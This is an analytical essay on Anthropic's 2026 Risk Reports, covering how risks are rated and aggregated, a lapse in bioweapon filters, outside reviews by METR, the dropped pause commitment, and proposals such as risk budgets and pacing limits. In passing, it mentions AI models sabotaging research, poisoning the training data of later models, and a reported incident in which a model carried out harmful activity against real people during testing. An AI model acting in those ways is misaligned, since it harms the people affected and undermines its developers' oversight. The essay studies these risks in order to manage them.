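For each kind of threat, staff assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. They then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. They also review models the company began using internally since the last report, and discuss whether the decisions to use them still seem reasonable given what it has learned.

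The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. That should make it harder to overlook a total that grows through many small increases.

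Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Its safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, includes sections on how the model changed the analysis in the previous Risk Report. A series of slightly better models might never trigger this requirement, because each published analysis can raise the level the next model has to exceed. But the next regular report, due at most six months after the last one, would still have to cover them.

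### How much do the reports add up?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes itself as "a risk assessment of Anthropic's activities as a whole". The company gave these ratings:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models that an organisation relies on | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research in important fields | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
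| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In the summary, Anthropic concluded that the risk from each threat was low, and that its work so far therefore passed a cost-benefit test for society. This brackets the benefits more broadly than the risks. It counts the benefits of keeping the whole company in a position to do useful things, but it rates the four risks separately, even though four low risks can add up to a total that isn't low.

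Adding the risks would be easy if the words describing them had numbers attached. Suppose "very low" meant at most a 0.01% chance of catastrophe a year, and "low" meant at most 0.1%. The total would then be at most 0.13% a year. These ranges are made up, as the summary gives none.

The report also doesn't add up the risks from each model. It mostly analyzes Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and covers the others more briefly. This is sensible if the best model poses nearly all the danger. But if that model carried a risk of 0.1% a year and five older models each carried an independent risk of 0.06%, the total would be about 0.4% a year, four times the risk from the best model alone.

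For known weapons, Anthropic examined both Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, which was its most capable model with only the weaker protections. An attacker might prefer a less capable model that is easier to misuse, so the newest model isn't always the right one to examine.

The reports do count some of the risk that a model adds to later models. Anthropic considered whether a model might poison the training data of future models, or leave weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could exploit. It gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by half or more.

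The ratings don't add up risk over time. Each rating is tied to a coverage date but has no stated period, so a company could publish the same rating twice a year forever while its total risk kept growing. The policy doesn't require the company to forecast how many models it will release or to include their risk.

Anthropic's use of "absolute" in the February report can also mislead. It refers to the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This is a good way to check whether the company's standards would be adequate for everyone. But the actual total depends on what competitors do, and some may be much less careful.

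Finally, a bad result wouldn't necessarily block the next release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about a report and could stop a release, but the policy sets no level of total risk at which they must do so. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, become stricter about new risks once a plant's total risk passes a fixed limit.

### How the ratings changed during 2026

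After the February report, Anthropic published an analysis of Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The company judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it with its safeguards removed and with internet access, according to 吕's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026).

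A rise like this is much easier to see in a periodic report than in a series of release documents, each of which compares a model with the one before. But nobody outside the company can tell how large the rise was, because going from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or that it became fifty times higher.

Anthropic's August report also covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it but was using it heavily for coding, other agent work and generating data. If Model 2 were misaligned, it could do much of its damage inside the company, so a developer that counted only releases would miss most of the risk.

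Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly in response. That may have been right, since a risk can rise and still be worth taking. But the company had not said beforehand what rating would make it slow down, so nobody could check its decision against a rule.

### An eleven-month gap in the safeguards

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that most of the press had missed the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on conversations with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to 吕, the gap affected about 50,000 contractors, and a later review found no evidence of misuse.

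In February, when Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low, the gap had been open for about nine months. The company had listed the filters among its main protections, so any total risk it calculated then would have rested on a false assumption.

Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, so 5% get through. If it doesn't run on a tenth of requests, 14.5% get through, nearly three times as many. The real effect was probably smaller, because contractors are a limited group hired by the company, and most have no interest in weapons. But tests of how well a filter works can't reveal that it isn't running on some requests.

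The gap lasted long enough to affect several models, so it is a possible common cause. A committee reviewing one new model has little reason to re-examine a safeguard it approved a year earlier. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from what it said last time, so someone has to check for them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found the August report moderately reassuring, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He added that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst ones.

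### Can outsiders check the ratings?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both reports. It mostly agreed with Anthropic's ratings but disagreed about the evidence for them.

In its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff, which provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and people tend to answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

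Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but if METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

The reviews of the August report came in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on July 15 was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

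Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is a plausible cause, and progress is on course to speed up further. According to 吕, Anthropic judged that AI had greatly accelerated its research but had not yet made it twice as fast as it would be without AI.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Extra staff or computing power could explain some of the increase, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold a week before the August report's coverage date, clarifying that steady overall progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed dramatically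 without AI.

Several of the policy's strictest rules depend on this threshold. If a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. Most of Anthropic's commitments to delay development also concern such models. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so METR and Anthropic can agree that the risk is low and still disagree about which rules should apply.

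Outsiders also can't fully check METR's work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company explained that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a safety review that sped up other developers could increase the total risk, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't follow its reasoning.

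Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for evaluators.

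If one threat is this hard to assess, adding several together won't make the result more reliable. But an outside group with access to a company's evidence could at least check whether the company had left anything out of the total.

### The dropped commitment to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This was its firmest promise to act on the risks it found. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, in the same policy revision that introduced Risk Reports, which examine its risks more broadly.

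Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the commitment was that overall risk depends on several developers. If a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued, it would lose its influence and its ability to do useful safety research, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The company had always been able to revise the commitment, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar ones.

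The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model over the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

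Neither case covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

The case against the change is that a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. A company about to lose its lead is a poor judge of whether the world would be safer if it carried on. Its competitors can use the same argument, and each may then continue because it expects the others to.

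In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example from the front of the race. He argues that this encourages competitors to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds to such doubts by saying that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies often become much more interested in it.

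Like other arguments from marginal risk, Anthropic's is weaker for dangers that competitors' models don't duplicate. For example, a pause would prevent Anthropic's own next model from sabotaging its research, whatever competitors did. The company could therefore have kept a narrower commitment to pause for dangers that arise inside it, though it would still lose ground to competitors during a pause.

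### A yearly risk tolerance

A stronger design would start with a numerical risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set this as a probability of harm of a given severity over a period of time. Since nobody can observe that probability directly, the developer then works out which test results would require which safeguards to keep the risk within the tolerance. Staff could still base everyday decisions on things they can measure, but they would have to explain how those measurements relate to the tolerance.

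A yearly risk tolerance that covers all of a company's models together doesn't allow more risk when the company releases models more often, but if each model has its own tolerance, the total risk allowed grows with every new model.

The limit also resets every year, so the total risk it allows keeps growing. A developer that thinks the next few years are unusually dangerous might accept this, but one that expects to keep operating indefinitely would need to lower the limit over time.

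The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. METR's review of the February report supports this, since Anthropic struggled to justify even the words "very low" for one threat, and a percentage would be harder to justify.

A tolerance is still useful when risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose a company's best estimate of its yearly risk is 0.02%, and the plausible range runs from 0.002% to 0.2%. With a tolerance of 0.1%, it would pass on the best estimate and fail at the top of the range. If the company must pass at the top of the range, greater uncertainty makes passing harder, which gives it a reason to find better evidence or add safeguards.

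This would sometimes block a safe model just because people knew little about it. It would also reward a company for claiming a narrower range than the evidence supports, so outsiders would need to check both the range and the estimate.

A company could apply a risk tolerance using rough categories, without knowing exact probabilities. With the made-up ranges for Anthropic's ratings, raising the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" would raise the highest possible total from 0.13% to 0.22% a year, if the other ratings stayed the same. A company with a tolerance of 0.2% would then have to reduce some risk or show that the total was lower. For this to work, the company would have to choose the ranges and the tolerance before it knew the results.

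### A budget that releases share

A risk budget applies a yearly limit on total risk to each release decision. Suppose a company limits its total risk of catastrophe for the year to 0.1% and divides that into 100 points, each representing a 1 in 100,000 chance. For each new model, the company subtracts the model's expected risk over the rest of the year from this budget.

| Event | Change in points | Points left |
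|---|---|---|
| The year begins | | 100 |
| Older models will stay in use all year | −30 | 70 |
| The company releases model A in February | −25 | 45 |
| In June, staff find that a shared filter was off for some users | −20 | 25 |
| The company retires its oldest model early, in July | +10 | 35 |
| The company wants to release model B in September, at a cost of 40 | | Not enough |

Under a limit of 50 points per release, model B would pass easily. Under the budget, the company has to add safeguards until B adds no more than 35 points, retire another model, or wait for next year's budget. The filter that staff found in June affects the September decision, which it might not if a committee looked only at model B.

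The company adds the points, so its total may be too high if the models share faults. This errs on the side of caution, but the company might turn down a safe release because it counted the same danger twice.

The filter should count against the budget even though it turned out to have done no harm. If the company got its points back whenever nothing went wrong, it would have a full budget until the first catastrophe. The budget is meant for people who don't entirely trust the company's own weighing of risks and benefits, and they have good reason to count near misses.

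Another objection is that a company with a risk budget might try to use it all up. A manager with 35 points left in December might release a mediocre model before the points expire. Letting the company save points for later would remove the rush, but would also allow an especially risky year. It would be better to require that the benefits of each release justify its risk, even when there are points left. Anthropic already judges whether benefits justify its risks in its Risk Reports, although it doesn't have to make a new judgement for every release.

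The people who want to release model B also have a reason to score its risk at 35 points instead of 40, so someone else should do the scoring. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would be a good start, since they exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and people with close personal relationships there.

A risk budget at one company may not lower the total risk from all of them. Suppose the company holds back model B, and its customers switch to a competitor's model that adds 60 points of risk by the same measure, making the total 20 points higher than if the company had released B. That possibility doesn't mean every withheld model would have a more dangerous substitute. Some customers would keep using an older model, and some of B's risk might come from its use inside the company.

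A shared budget for the industry would solve this problem, but somebody would have to assess several companies in the same way. METR did something similar on a small scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, running a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily. They would probably be less willing to cooperate with a group that could stop one of them from releasing a model, so an industry-wide budget would almost certainly require a law.

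### Limits on pace

A simpler way to limit risk is to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for laws to pace the most advanced AI development. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the laws would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would place evaluators inside companies with the kind of access employees have. They would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. None of these measures caps total risk, but embedded evaluators would make a cap much easier to enforce.

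Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reported that this moved the start from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

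OpenAI has slowed down too, though mostly at release rather than before training. It gave up the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and in November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Delaying a release protects the public from that model, but staff may go on using it, as Anthropic's staff do with Model 2. A delay before training postpones the risks from both public release and internal use, because there is no model yet.

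Neither company said that it had slowed down because its total risk had grown too large.

A delay by itself lowers the risk in a given year, but not necessarily the risk from the whole series. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and each carries an independent 0.1% risk. It will release 15 models in five years, for a total risk of about 1.5%. If it adds six weeks before every model, it will release 11 in that time, for a total of about 1.1%. But if it still releases all 15, the total will reach the same 1.5% about 21 months later.

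The delay reduces the final total only if people use the time to make the models or the world safer. How much it helps depends on how fast safety work progresses. If a year of work halves the risk from a model, six weeks lowers it by about 8%. If a month of work halves it, six weeks lowers it by about 62%.

Critics of Amodei's essay mostly expect progress to be slow. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country probably won't be enough. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without falling behind China.

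Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is partly about what governments could agree to and partly about how quickly researchers will learn to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows.

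### A waiting period before AI helps to build AI

Anthropic's other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit.

The two-week waiting period would give staff some extra time to find problems before the model can influence its successors. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal use.

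But two weeks is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the proposal amounts to slowing to 85. Häggström supposes that once AI began to improve itself, it would take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. The six waiting periods would then total 84 days.

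The promise also requires a fixed wait rather than a passing test result. If staff found something worrying on day 13, the promise would not stop them from using the model for research on day 15, although other rules might. A waiting period that ended only when the model passed certain tests would protect better against a dangerous model and delay a safe one less. But it would also give the company a reason to make the tests easy, so outside evaluators would need some say over them.

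All of these delays have drawbacks. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. People who would benefit from a new model also have to wait, and an older, less safe model may stay in use for longer.

A company could limit these drawbacks by tying its pace to its total risk. It might start its next training run on schedule if its overall rating stayed "very low", delay it by three months if the rating rose to "low", and stop if the rating rose further. Anthropic already rates its overall risk this way and has now shown it can postpone a training run. It would have to set the delays before it knew the next rating, and let someone outside the company check that rating.
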